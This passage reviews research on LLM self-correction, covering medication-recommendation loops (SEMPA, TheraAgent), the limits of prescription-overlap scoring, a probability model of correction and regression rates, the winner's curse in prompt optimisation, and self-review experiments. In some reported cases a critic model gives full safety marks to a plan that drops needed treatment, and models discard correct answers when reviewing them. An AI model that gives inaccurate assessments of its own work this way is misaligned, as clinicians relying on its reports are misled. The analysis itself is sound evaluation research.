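MANANA's lessons are fixed before a new patient arrives, and nothing checks the answer for that patient. SEMPA, described in *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), adds such a check. It uses one model, GLM-5, in two roles. A proposer drafts a list of drugs, and a critic scores the list for diagnosis coverage, safety, drug mechanism and logic, and writes objections. The proposer then redrafts the list. The exchange ends after five rounds, or earlier if the critic's score rises by less than 0.15. A program then applies fixed rules meant to remove contraindicated drugs and limit interactions.

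The critic and the proposer are the same model, but their prompts contain entries from DrugBank, a drug database, as well as the patient's record. Without those entries, this would be intrinsic self-correction. One worked case is a 71-year-old with heart failure and poor kidney function. The first draft included metformin, which becomes riskier as kidney function falls, and ketorolac, which can damage the kidneys. The critic objected to both, and the proposer replaced them. When the researchers removed the DrugBank entries, these objections disappeared, along with a later one about bleeding risk, so in this case, at least, the useful feedback came from the database.

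SEMPA also learns from past prescriptions. Before the test, a program sorted earlier cases by a score that included overlap with the real prescription. The model then read the better and worse cases and rewrote the instructions for both roles. The researchers froze these instructions and tested the system on 100 hospital encounters from MIMIC-IV, a set of records from one US hospital.

The main measure was the Jaccard score, the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. SEMPA scored 0.312, and SafeDrug, the best of four earlier systems trained on prescription data, scored 0.307. Two lists of 20 drugs that score 0.31 share nine or ten drugs.

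Jiang and colleagues also report a 57.7% improvement in F1, another measure of overlap, from 0.463 to 0.730. This number is hard to interpret because the F1 score counts any drug in the right class as correct, while SEMPA's Jaccard score counts only the exact drug. With exact matching, a Jaccard score of 0.312 would correspond to an F1 of at most about 0.48. Class matching also seems very lenient towards language models. Reflexion, running on the same GLM-5, had a Jaccard score of only 0.012, yet its F1 of 0.515 was higher than SafeDrug's.

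Reflexion scored almost zero, while a single prompt to GLM-5 without any revision had a Jaccard score of 0.147. Jiang and colleagues blame confirmation bias in a model that critiques itself. The Reflexion baseline could also have malfunctioned, for example by returning text that the scoring program couldn't match to drug names.

The researchers removed SEMPA's parts one at a time. The interaction rate in the table reflects how many pairs of drugs on a list are known to interact.

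| Version | Jaccard | Interaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.312 | 0.017 |
| Without the critic | 0.187 | 0.000 |
| Without retrieved drug information | 0.261 | 0.013 |
| Without rewritten instructions | 0.296 | 0.019 |
| Without the safety rules | 0.295 | 0.018 |

The critic clearly matters to this system, but the reason is less clear. Jiang and colleagues explain that without a critic, the proposer produces short, cautious lists. Yet in their worked case, the first draft listed 22 drugs, and the exchange with the critic cut it to 9. They also didn't test a version that made the same number of model calls without criticism. The effect of the rewritten instructions is small enough that, on 100 encounters, it could be due to chance.

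The safety rules had almost no effect on drug interactions, probably because the program removes interacting drugs only when a list's severity-weighted interaction score exceeds 0.5. If that score is on the same scale as the reported interaction rates, a typical list scores far below the limit. In a separate test, raising the limit to 1, which switches the rule off, increased the interaction rate only from 0.012 to 0.013. SEMPA's rate is much lower than SafeDrug's 0.076, but most of that difference must come from the earlier steps.

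The critic could also make plans worse. Jiang and colleagues examined the 23 encounters with the lowest Jaccard scores. In eight of them, the critic warned of kidney or liver damage, and the proposer dropped the whole class of drugs when it could have lowered the dose. The critic then gave the new list full marks for safety and did not penalise the missing treatment. In six others, the critic and proposer went back and forth over conflicting guidelines until they reached the round limit.

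### A model that marks its own treatment plans

*TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on the model's own judgement. DeepSeek-R1 writes a treatment plan and then, in a separate call, scores it for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and harm control. The scoring prompt contains cases that experts have marked. The next round's prompt includes the three best plans so far with their critiques. After at most ten rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring of the last three plans, rather than automatically returning the final one.

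Li and colleagues tested TheraAgent mainly on simulated health conversations, not patient records. They selected 1,241 conversations about treatment from OpenAI's HealthBench, where each conversation has a marking scheme written by physicians, and had GPT-4.1 mark the answers. TheraAgent scored 48.9, compared with 42.9 for a single answer from DeepSeek-R1 and 44.3 for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the other models.

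In a separate set of tests, Li and colleagues varied the feedback. A single pass scored 41.2, a loop with a plain judging prompt 48.5, and a loop with both the scoring dimensions and the marked examples 52.4. Looping with the plain prompt accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Letting the judge also look up clinical guidelines reduced the score to 46.0. Li and colleagues suspect that the guidelines didn't suit HealthBench's international cases. On 35 published Chinese cases, giving the judge guidelines raised the average score from 89.4 to 92.7, though those marks may have come from the system's own judge. Outside information seems to help when it applies to the patient.

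This ablation compares the whole loop with a single pass. Ten rounds take 20 model calls and cost 64 times as much, and there is no control in which the model writes ten independent plans and the judge picks the best. However, one result suggests that the content of the feedback matters. Two versions both drafted and judged repeatedly, but the one that showed the model its three best earlier plans scored 52.4, while the one that showed it all of them scored 48.6.

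On 219 neurology cases, the judge's scores had a median correlation of 0.71 with HealthBench's, compared with 0.22 for ROUGE-1. In that test the judge had an ideal answer for each case, which it doesn't have when it marks a new plan, so the 0.71 probably overstates the quality of the feedback inside the loop.

Li and colleagues also had licensed physicians compare plans for the 35 Chinese cases without knowing who or what had written them. The physicians preferred TheraAgent's plan to DeepSeek-R1's single answer in 63% of cases. This is the only one of these prescribing studies in which clinicians compared a model's revised plans with its unrevised ones. In one case of lung disease, the single answer prescribed a third of the required dose of one drug, and the revised plan corrected the dose.

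### Why a matching prescription may not be a good one

PharmacyGPT, MANANA and SEMPA were all scored mainly on how closely they matched what doctors had prescribed. A system can do well on this measure even if its prescriptions barely depend on the patient. GAMENet, an earlier system in SEMPA's comparison, gave nearly all 100 patients the same list of 25 drugs. Its Jaccard score was 0.301, only 0.010 below SEMPA's. Hospital patients receive many of the same drugs for pain, nausea and constipation, so a fixed list of common drugs overlaps with most prescriptions. The list will miss the drug that a patient needs for an unusual disease, but this lowers the score no more than missing a laxative does.

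A mismatch isn't necessarily an error either. In SEMPA's worked case, the doctor had prescribed warfarin and the system chose apixaban, another drug that prevents clots, because of the patient's bleeding risk. Exact matching counts this as a mistake. Before building MANANA, Rajesh and colleagues had two neurologists review a simpler system's output for 60 visits by 20 patients, including 13 patients chosen because the system's predictions were wrong. The neurologists accepted the output in 104 of 120 judgments. Assuming three visits per patient, they accepted it in at least 62 of the 78 judgments about those 13 patients. They could see three options and the model's reasoning, which may have made them more generous, but exact matching still rejects some reasonable plans.

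The recorded prescription may be a compromise. Rajesh and colleagues point out that it reflects what the clinic has in stock, what the family can afford and whether the child is likely to return for follow-up. One neurologist noted that valproate is more widely available in Uganda than levetiracetam and that the national formulary provides it. A system that learns to prefer valproate is more useful in the clinic today, but it could keep that preference after supplies improve. In another case, a reviewer slightly disagreed with the doctor's decision to leave the doses unchanged while the seizures continued.

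Matching drug names also overlooks doses, which can matter more than the choice of drug. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a model recommended 250 ml of very concentrated saline for a patient with raised pressure in the skull, where the usual dose is 30 ml. A pharmacist would see a potentially fatal error, but a drug-name score would count the recommendation as correct, and ROUGE-1 would penalise only a single wrong number.

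That example comes from the kind of expert review that PharmacyGPT lacked, and several of the same researchers took part. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed plans that four 2023 models had written, without a revision loop, for seven invented cases. They would have continued 67% of the drugs that GPT-4 recommended. They found at least one potentially life-threatening recommendation in 8 of 49 reviews for GPT-4, compared with 28 of 49 for Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but expert review still separates dangerous errors from matters of preference, which an overlap score can't do. The review also showed that the models tended to copy a patient's current drugs without assessing whether they were still needed. A test based on past prescriptions can reward that copying, because the doctor often continued the same drugs.

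However, experts disagree with each other. In each of GPT-3.5's seven plans, at least one of the seven pharmacists found a life-threatening recommendation, but only 19 of the 49 reviews reported one. A panel is therefore more informative than a single reviewer, particularly if it records how serious each error is.

Reviewers may also favour plans that look thorough. In TheraAgent's test, physicians preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in 86% of the 35 cases. If they were right, matching the treating doctor would be the wrong goal for most of those patients. But the doctors' plans were short summaries written for published case reports, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries often left out decision criteria and monitoring details. The physicians may have preferred the system's longer plans because they included more of the reasoning.

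Neither kind of test shows what would have happened to the patients. Rajesh and colleagues looked separately at visits where seizures had become less frequent, and MANANA's specialist version matched the prescription at 86.0% of them. They explain that the improvement happened before the visit, so it can't show that the drugs prescribed there worked.

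## When repeated revision should raise accuracy: a simple probability model

Ma and colleagues ran ImpressionGPT for 17 rounds without counting how many impressions each round corrected or made worse. From those two counts, one can calculate whether another round is likely to help and where accuracy will settle if the rounds continue.

### From one round to many

Let a be accuracy before a round, p the correction rate and q the regression rate. The answers that are right after the round are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

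new accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, with p = 30% and q = 10%. Revision fixes 12 of the 40 wrong answers and breaks 6 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises to 66%. The next round raises it only to 69.6%, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. Gains and losses balance when (1 − a)p = aq, which gives

break-even accuracy = p ÷ (p + q)

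In the example, this is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. Each round multiplies the distance from the break-even point by 1 − p − q, here 0.6, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, then 5.4, and so on. Writing b for the break-even accuracy and a₀ for the starting accuracy:

accuracy after t rounds = b + (1 − p − q)ᵗ × (a₀ − b)

With the same rates, a model that started at 90% would fall towards 75%, because the final accuracy doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Individual answers keep changing after the average has settled. At 75%, each round still fixes 7.5 answers in 100 and breaks another 7.5, so stopping one round later would give the same accuracy with some different mistakes.

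The break-even condition means that revision helps only if q is less than p(1 − a) ÷ a. This limit tightens as accuracy rises, because the model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. Reitich calculates that the correction rate must be more than 3 times the regression rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, even a model that fixed every error would lose accuracy if it broke more than about 5% of its right answers.

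Two models that Zhang tested on yes-or-no reading questions illustrate this. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, which puts its break-even point at about 87%. It started above that point, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected only 20.7% of its wrong answers, but it changed just 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its break-even point was about 94%. It started below that point, and its accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.6%.

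### Two models that start at 35%

Stav and colleagues report fixed and broken answers as shares of all questions, so the table below converts them into correction and regression rates. It covers Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks, and Mistral Large on the logic formulas (SAT).

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | Mistral Large, SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 35.0% | 34.6% |
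| Fixed, as a share of all questions | 12.75% | 32.5% |
| Broken, as a share of all questions | 13.25% | 2.1% |
| Correction rate p | 12.75 ÷ 65.0 = 19.6% | 32.5 ÷ 65.4 = 49.7% |
| Regression rate q | 13.25 ÷ 35.0 = 37.9% | 2.1 ÷ 34.6 = 6.1% |
| Break-even accuracy | 19.6 ÷ 57.5 = 34% | 49.7 ÷ 55.8 = 89% |

Haiku started almost exactly at its break-even point. If its rates stayed the same, its accuracy would remain near 34% in further rounds, with about 13% of all answers changing from wrong to right each time and a similar share changing from right to wrong. Mistral started 54 percentage points below its break-even point. Its accuracy rose to 65% after one round and, at constant rates, would reach about 78%, 84% and 87% over the next three. Stav and colleagues ran only the first round, so the figures for later rounds are extrapolations.

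Both break-even points are also uncertain. With 400 questions, sampling error means Haiku's could be anywhere from about 27% to 41%. Mistral's published percentages are consistent with a set of 234 formulas. If that is the correct size, its regression rate is based on only five right answers that became wrong, and its break-even point could be anywhere from about 78% to 96%. The two ranges are still far apart. The task matters as well as the model, because on the logic formulas Haiku fixed 73% of its errors and made none of its right answers wrong.

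### How well the formula fits real loops

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation and tested it. They took the definitions of their two rates from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), where the "critique score" is p and the "confidence level" is 1 − q. They measured both rates in one round of revision, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and then ran the five rounds. The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets, though not every combination.

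The predicted curves lie close to the measured ones in the published plots, although Yang and colleagues don't report an average error. They also replaced Llama's first answers with chosen mixtures of right and wrong ones. Its accuracy settled at the same level whether it started at 0%, 100% or in between, as the formula predicts. When they used oracle feedback to protect right answers, q became zero and accuracy rose towards 100%. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell round by round towards a lower break-even point. This result shows that the break-even point, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is one only for a loop that starts below it.

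Five rounds may be a weak test of this model. In the two cases from Stav and colleagues, 1 − p − q is about 0.43 and 0.44, so accuracy would move about 80% of the way to the break-even point in two rounds. Many other models would also predict a curve that moves quickly and then flattens.

Liu and Meng (2026) independently arrived at the same break-even rule in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. Across seven models and three datasets, they found that revision avoided a loss of accuracy only when the regression rate was below 0.5%. That can't be a general limit, since Mistral gained 30 points on the logic formulas with a regression rate of 6%. But the formula gives about the same limit, 0.53%, for a model that is already 95% accurate and has a correction rate of 10%.

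Liu and Meng also changed the prompt to make GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first. This lowered its regression rate from 2% to zero and turned a 6.2-point loss into a 0.2-point gain. A 2% regression rate can cause a loss of at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

### When the rates change

The formula assumes that p and q are the same in every round. This is unlikely when some questions are much harder than others, because the easy errors get fixed first. For example, suppose 50 of 100 wrong answers each have an 80% chance of repair in every round, the other 50 have no chance, and revision never breaks a right answer. The first round fixes 40 of the 100 errors, or 40%. Only 10 of the 60 errors left are repairable, so the second round fixes 8, or 13%. The third fixes fewer than 2 of the remaining 52. If the first round's rate held, the loop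 would eventually fix every error, but it actually leaves half of them in place.

Studies of repeated revision disagree on whether these rates stay constant across rounds. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant over several rounds for Llama 3 8B. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that revision added almost no new information after the first of up to five passes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude rose until the third, reaching 68% and 61%. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery from an error depended overwhelmingly on the task. If that holds elsewhere, a benchmark's overall correction rate averages over questions that a loop soon fixes and questions that it never fixes.

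A change in the mix of questions can also make a prediction less accurate. Reitich measured the two rates on arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nesting. For one pair of models, the pooled rates predicted accuracy on new problems with the same mix with an average error of about 1 point. When the test problems all had the same level of nesting, the average error grew to 7 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to about 4 points. A hospital that measured p and q on routine prescriptions should therefore not expect them to hold on a ward with many cases of kidney failure.

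The formula also assumes that a round's outcome depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on earlier rounds. Yang and colleagues came close to meeting this assumption by giving the model only its latest answer. Many agents keep earlier drafts and comments in the prompt, and this extra text can change the rates considerably. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material from Mistral. A loop that adds text in every round could therefore become more harmful as it continues.

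In another experiment, Reitich chained two different steps. Mistral re-solved problems with Llama's solutions in its prompt, and then Qwen 2.5 checked and repaired the results. The combined rates of the two steps matched the final outcome fairly well on average, but for one group of problems a combined rate was off by 13 percentage points.

These failures limit how far ahead the formula can forecast, but it can still describe one completed round, because the new accuracy is calculated directly from the counts.

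### Why the best-scoring prompt looks too good

A further problem with prompt optimisers is that the winning prompt's validation score is partly luck. Suppose an optimiser tests ten prompts on 150 cases each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 150), or 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner will therefore appear to be about 66% accurate, roughly 6 points more than it will achieve on new cases.

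Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes it to using the same cases both to choose the prompt and to estimate its accuracy. Trying more prompts increases the overstatement, but only slowly. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) give multipliers of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, compared with the 1.54 for ten. Using four times as many cases halves the overstatement, so with 600 cases it would be about 3 points.

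Optimisers usually try every prompt on the same cases, so the errors are not independent. A sample with many easy cases raises all ten scores together, so only the cases on which the prompts differ can put one ahead of another. In Hu and Tang's model, the overstatement for ten equally good prompts is 1.54 × √(d ÷ 2n), where n is the number of cases and d is the share of cases that exactly one of two prompts gets right.

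| Cases on which two prompts differ | Overstatement with 150 cases |
|---|---|
| 48% (independent errors) | 6.2 points |
| 24% | 4.4 points |
| 12% | 3.1 points |
| 0% | 0 points |

Rewrites of the same instruction tend to succeed and fail on many of the same cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that even unrelated models are likely to have positively correlated scores on the same questions. At the level of disagreement Hu and Tang measured between rewrites, the best-scoring of ten rewrites would score roughly 1.5 to 4 points above its true accuracy on 150 cases.

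The shared luck still affects the winner's reported accuracy. If two prompts differ on 24% of the cases, an unusually easy or hard sample will typically shift every score by about 3 points. Comparing the winner with the seed prompt on the same cases removes much of this shift. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the noise in the difference between two sets of scores can fall to zero when they are perfectly correlated.

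Choosing by score is still worthwhile when the prompts differ in true accuracy. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the luck specific to each prompt has the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of ten prompts will then score, on average, about 8.7 points above the average prompt. Half of that lead is luck, so the chosen prompt is better than average, but its measured improvement is twice the true one.

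The danger is greater when most rewrites are harmful. If a rewrite is truly 4 points worse than the current prompt, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points, a program that keeps any rewrite with a higher score will accept it about 16% of the time. When it does, the rewrite will appear to be about 2 points better on average.

Hu and Tang checked their model against loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. For the first rewrite accepted from the seed prompt, with 16 validation cases, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and they measured 9.1. But its predictions for individual settings were off by up to 6 points. The model also doesn't cover later rounds that reuse the same cases, because the current prompt's score is already partly due to luck on those cases.

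A rising validation score is weak evidence of progress for the same reason. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, prove that the best validation score in their optimiser can never fall, even if every rewrite is useless, because the program stores each score and keeps the highest. They acknowledge that the final prompt's validation score is biased upward, and they report its accuracy on a separate test set, which is free of that bias. Xu, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, add that even an unbiased score for one winning prompt doesn't measure how well the optimiser would do if run again on a different sample. A hospital that plans to re-optimise its prompts whenever it changes models would also need an estimate of that.

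## Experiments in which a model reviews its own answers without outside feedback

Whether review helps depends on a model's correction and regression rates when it relies only on its own judgement. Since 2023, researchers have measured these rates by having a model answer a set of questions, read its answers and then answer again. Accuracy fell by half in some experiments, while in others the model corrected most of its errors.

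### The first tests, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Huang and colleagues repeated earlier experiments that had shown large gains. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and 100 questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory (HotpotQA). After the model gave its first answer, they prompted it to review that answer and write feedback, then prompted it again to answer the question using the feedback. GPT-3.5 answered every question, while GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each of the two larger sets.

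| Percentage right | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With oracle stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

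Some of these losses are small. GPT-3.5 lost one question on HotpotQA, and GPT-4 lost 13 out of 200 on GSM8K. But on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 had about 460 fewer correct answers after one round of review. If the model had ignored its first answer and tried the question again, its accuracy would on average have stayed the same, so the review itself caused the drop. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question. A prompt that asks the model to find problems with its answer can therefore push it from a correct option to a plausible wrong one.

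In two problems from their appendix, the same review procedure corrected one answer and made another wrong. In the first, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests, then also multiplied by 0.75, and got $18. On review, it corrected the double counting and reached the right answer, $24. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated $2.50 a day, or $75 over 30 days. On review, it reported a mistake in that calculation and replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

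The last column of the table shows results from the same loop, except that a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the answer was right. This oracle stopping protects right answers from revision, and it reproduced the gains that earlier papers had reported. It also makes a model that judges its own answers poorly appear to review them well. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. If a program replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random pick from the remaining options and had two tries, it would fix half of the errors and score about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 scored with its written reviews.

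### Spending the same calls on a vote

Two rounds of review take five model calls, compared with one for an unreviewed answer. An obvious alternative is to use those calls to sample several independent answers and return the most common one, a method known as self-consistency. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on GSM8K with one answer, 82.5% with a vote of three, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine.

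They also compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of the model read and criticise each other's answers, using the same number of responses for each method. Debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, which was 2 and 5 points below voting. They see debate mainly as another way to pool several attempts and think the criticism adds little.

On the same set of problems, self-review using five calls lowered accuracy by about a point, while a vote among three answers raised it by almost six. These results come from separate experiments with slightly different versions of GPT-3.5, not a direct comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that voting works better. A fair test of any review loop should therefore include a vote with the same number of calls, and few of the later experiments do.

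Voting requires answers that a program can count, such as letters or numbers, so it doesn't transfer easily to a radiology Impression. It also can't help when the model makes the same mistake on most attempts. If a model never learned the kidney threshold in the invented antibiotic case, nine drafts may well give the same wrong interval.

In a 2024 literature survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of correction using only feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers break into parts that are easy to verify. Correction did work where reliable outside feedback was available, and large-scale fine-tuning (further training of the model itself) could also enable it.

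### Medical exam questions

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on three sets of medical questions: MedQA, from US licensing exams; HeadQA, from Spanish specialist exams; and PubMedQA, about the findings of research abstracts. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. A second prompt then told the model to act as a critical reviewer and either accept the reasoning and answer or write new ones. This review was repeated until the model accepted its answer or had completed ten reviews.

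| | Questions | GPT-4o, % right | Net change in right answers | GPT-4o mini, % right | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.80 → 88.80 | about +13 | 74.80 → 76.00 | about +15 |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.39 → 90.57 | −2 | 79.10 → 79.10 | 0 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.80 → 69.00 | −9 | 71.60 → 69.60 | −10 |

Over all 2,017 questions, GPT-4o ended with about two more right answers than it started with, and GPT-4o mini with about five more. GPT-4o's drop of almost one percentage point on HeadQA amounts to two questions.

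It is harder to tell whether the PubMedQA losses are due to chance, because Zhan and colleagues report only net changes. A net loss of nine right answers would rarely happen by chance if the model changed nine right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, but it easily could if the model changed 30 and corrected 21. Zhan and colleagues suggest that errors on PubMedQA come from misreading the evidence in the abstract, and that a model rereading its own argument tends to justify the same misreading.

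Results from the stopping rule offer some support for that. GPT-4o approved more than 85% of its answers to each set of questions at the first review, so it revised fewer than 75 on PubMedQA. It had answered 146 of those questions wrongly, so it must have approved at least 71 wrong answers, about half of its errors. Accuracy levelled off after a few rounds of review, except that GPT-4o mini's score on MedQA kept moving up and down.

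Both models date from 2024 and were nearly two years old when the study appeared in April 2026.

### Answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues published a more favourable result two months later. They tested five models on logic formulas (SAT), hard reasoning tasks (BBEH), expert-level academic questions (the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) and three word games. One round of review produced a statistically significant improvement on every benchmark when the five models' results were pooled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after review on three of the benchmarks.

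| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The SAT gains are far larger than the others, as expected for formulas that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each formula is a list of short conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x1 is true or x15 is false", and the model must find values that meet every condition. One printed example has 19 variables and 40 conditions.

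Some of the improvement on SAT may come from the instructions. The first prompt told the model to analyse the formula and give an assignment, while the review prompt told it to check each condition one by one. Stav and colleagues kept extra information about the task out of their review prompts, but the checking procedure is still help that the first attempt didn't get. A better comparison would have been a single prompt that included the same procedure, as with Self-Refine's required-concepts task.

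They didn't compare review with repeated sampling either. Voting among sampled answers suits SAT badly because a formula can have many solutions, but a short program can check a proposed solution almost instantly, so an agent could sample two and keep whichever one passes. The tasks on which a model checks itself best are often ones like this, where a program can do the checking instead.

The pattern also appears within BBEH, though less clearly. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rated how easy it is to verify an answer in each of its 23 tasks. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from review. Review raised scores by 12.7 points on time arithmetic and lowered them by 4.3 on movie recommendations, where there is little to check an answer against. But the biggest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic-grid puzzles, which the raters placed below average for ease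 of checking, and the task they rated easiest to check gained only 3.1.

The word game Codenames has no answer key, and a good move is largely a matter of taste. In a test based on the game, the model is given six words and has to write a one-word clue that points to three of them and away from the other three. In a separate call, the model guesses from the clue, gaining a point for each target and losing one for each decoy. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its own clues, it replaced 98.7% of them, although its instructions were to accept a good clue unchanged. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

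Frequent revision isn't always harmful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29. Haiku's revision rate also varied between tasks, and it changed only 2.1% of its moves in Hangman. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a very high revision rate as a sign that the review prompt needs changing. An agent's developer can measure that rate without knowing any of the right answers.

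### Starting from a low score

A low starting score also favours review, as the HLE results show. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 22 of the 200 questions correctly. When it reviewed its answers, it changed 17 of those 22 to wrong answers, a regression rate of 77%, and corrected 22 of the 178 wrong ones. Its total rose from 22 to 27 even though it had abandoned most of its original correct answers.

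GPT-4o, by contrast, started at 91.4% accuracy on HeadQA. At that level, review helps only if the correction rate is more than ten times the regression rate. This difference in starting accuracy explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies, because Stav and colleagues found almost no relation between starting accuracy and the gain from review across the BBEH tasks (a rank correlation of 0.05).

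In some experiments the starting score is low because the first attempt was handicapped. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averages the results over several models. Four of the methods use no outside information:

- RCI, the review-and-rewrite design that Huang and colleagues had tested
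- Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions that would check its answer, answers them separately and then revises
- Self-Refine
- Reflexion with its search tools removed

The most striking gains were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%, and Chain-of-Verification raised it to 37.4%. But GPQA questions normally come with four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first answers scored below that, which suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the only problem. Many answers may have been in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, or the researchers may have removed the options. If review mainly fixed the format, a better first prompt would have done the same.

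The Self-Refine comparison also used unequal prompts. The plain baseline received only the question and a request to put the final answer in a box, while Self-Refine's first prompt also contained nine worked examples with solutions written as Python code. The reported gain therefore combines the effects of the examples, writing code and revising. The examples could also mislead the model. In one printed run, the question asked for the degree of a polynomial, but the model reviewed an unrelated sum about cars in a parking lot and returned the answer to that sum, 5, when the degree was 4.

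The gains were smaller where the baseline was more believable. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Self-Refine added 6.7 points and Chain-of-Verification 4.2, while RCI lost 0.2. RCI also lost 3.7 points on CommonSenseQA and 5.3 on programming problems. Huang and colleagues had found similar but larger declines with the same design.

Tie and colleagues also measured correction and regression rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification. Overall, it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and changed 7.5% of right ones to wrong, which they interpret as evidence that correction works and introduces few errors. Combining the rates for each dataset with Claude's accuracy before review implies that accuracy would rise from 32% to about 51% on GPQA, but only from 81.3% to 81.5% on AQUA, a set of algebra questions, and from 88.3% to 88.5% on HotpotQA. The rates on AQUA and HotpotQA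 were similar to or better than those on GPQA, but Claude had so few wrong answers to correct that corrections would barely outnumber new errors.

CorrectBench also casts doubt on Llama-3.1-8B's large gain on GSM8K in Zhang's experiments, from 17.4% to 43.0%. In CorrectBench, the same model scored 81.6% on a sample of GSM8K with one plain prompt and no review. Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar gap, scoring 21.7% in Zhang's experiments and 90.2% in CorrectBench. Zhang's first prompts or output limits probably prevented these models from working through the problems. If so, the review recovered some of the accuracy lost to the set-up, and a developer would gain much more by fixing the first prompt.

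### The wording of the review

Huang and colleagues used a prompt for GPT-3.5 that told it to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. They therefore tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. None raised accuracy above that of the first answers. The wording affected how much accuracy fell, but not consistently across benchmarks. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K was 62.0% before review. After one review, it fell to 43.5% with a prompt that described the answer as possibly correct or incorrect, and to 58.0% with a prompt that asked the model to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the second prompt did worse, with 24.0% accuracy against 37.5% for the first.

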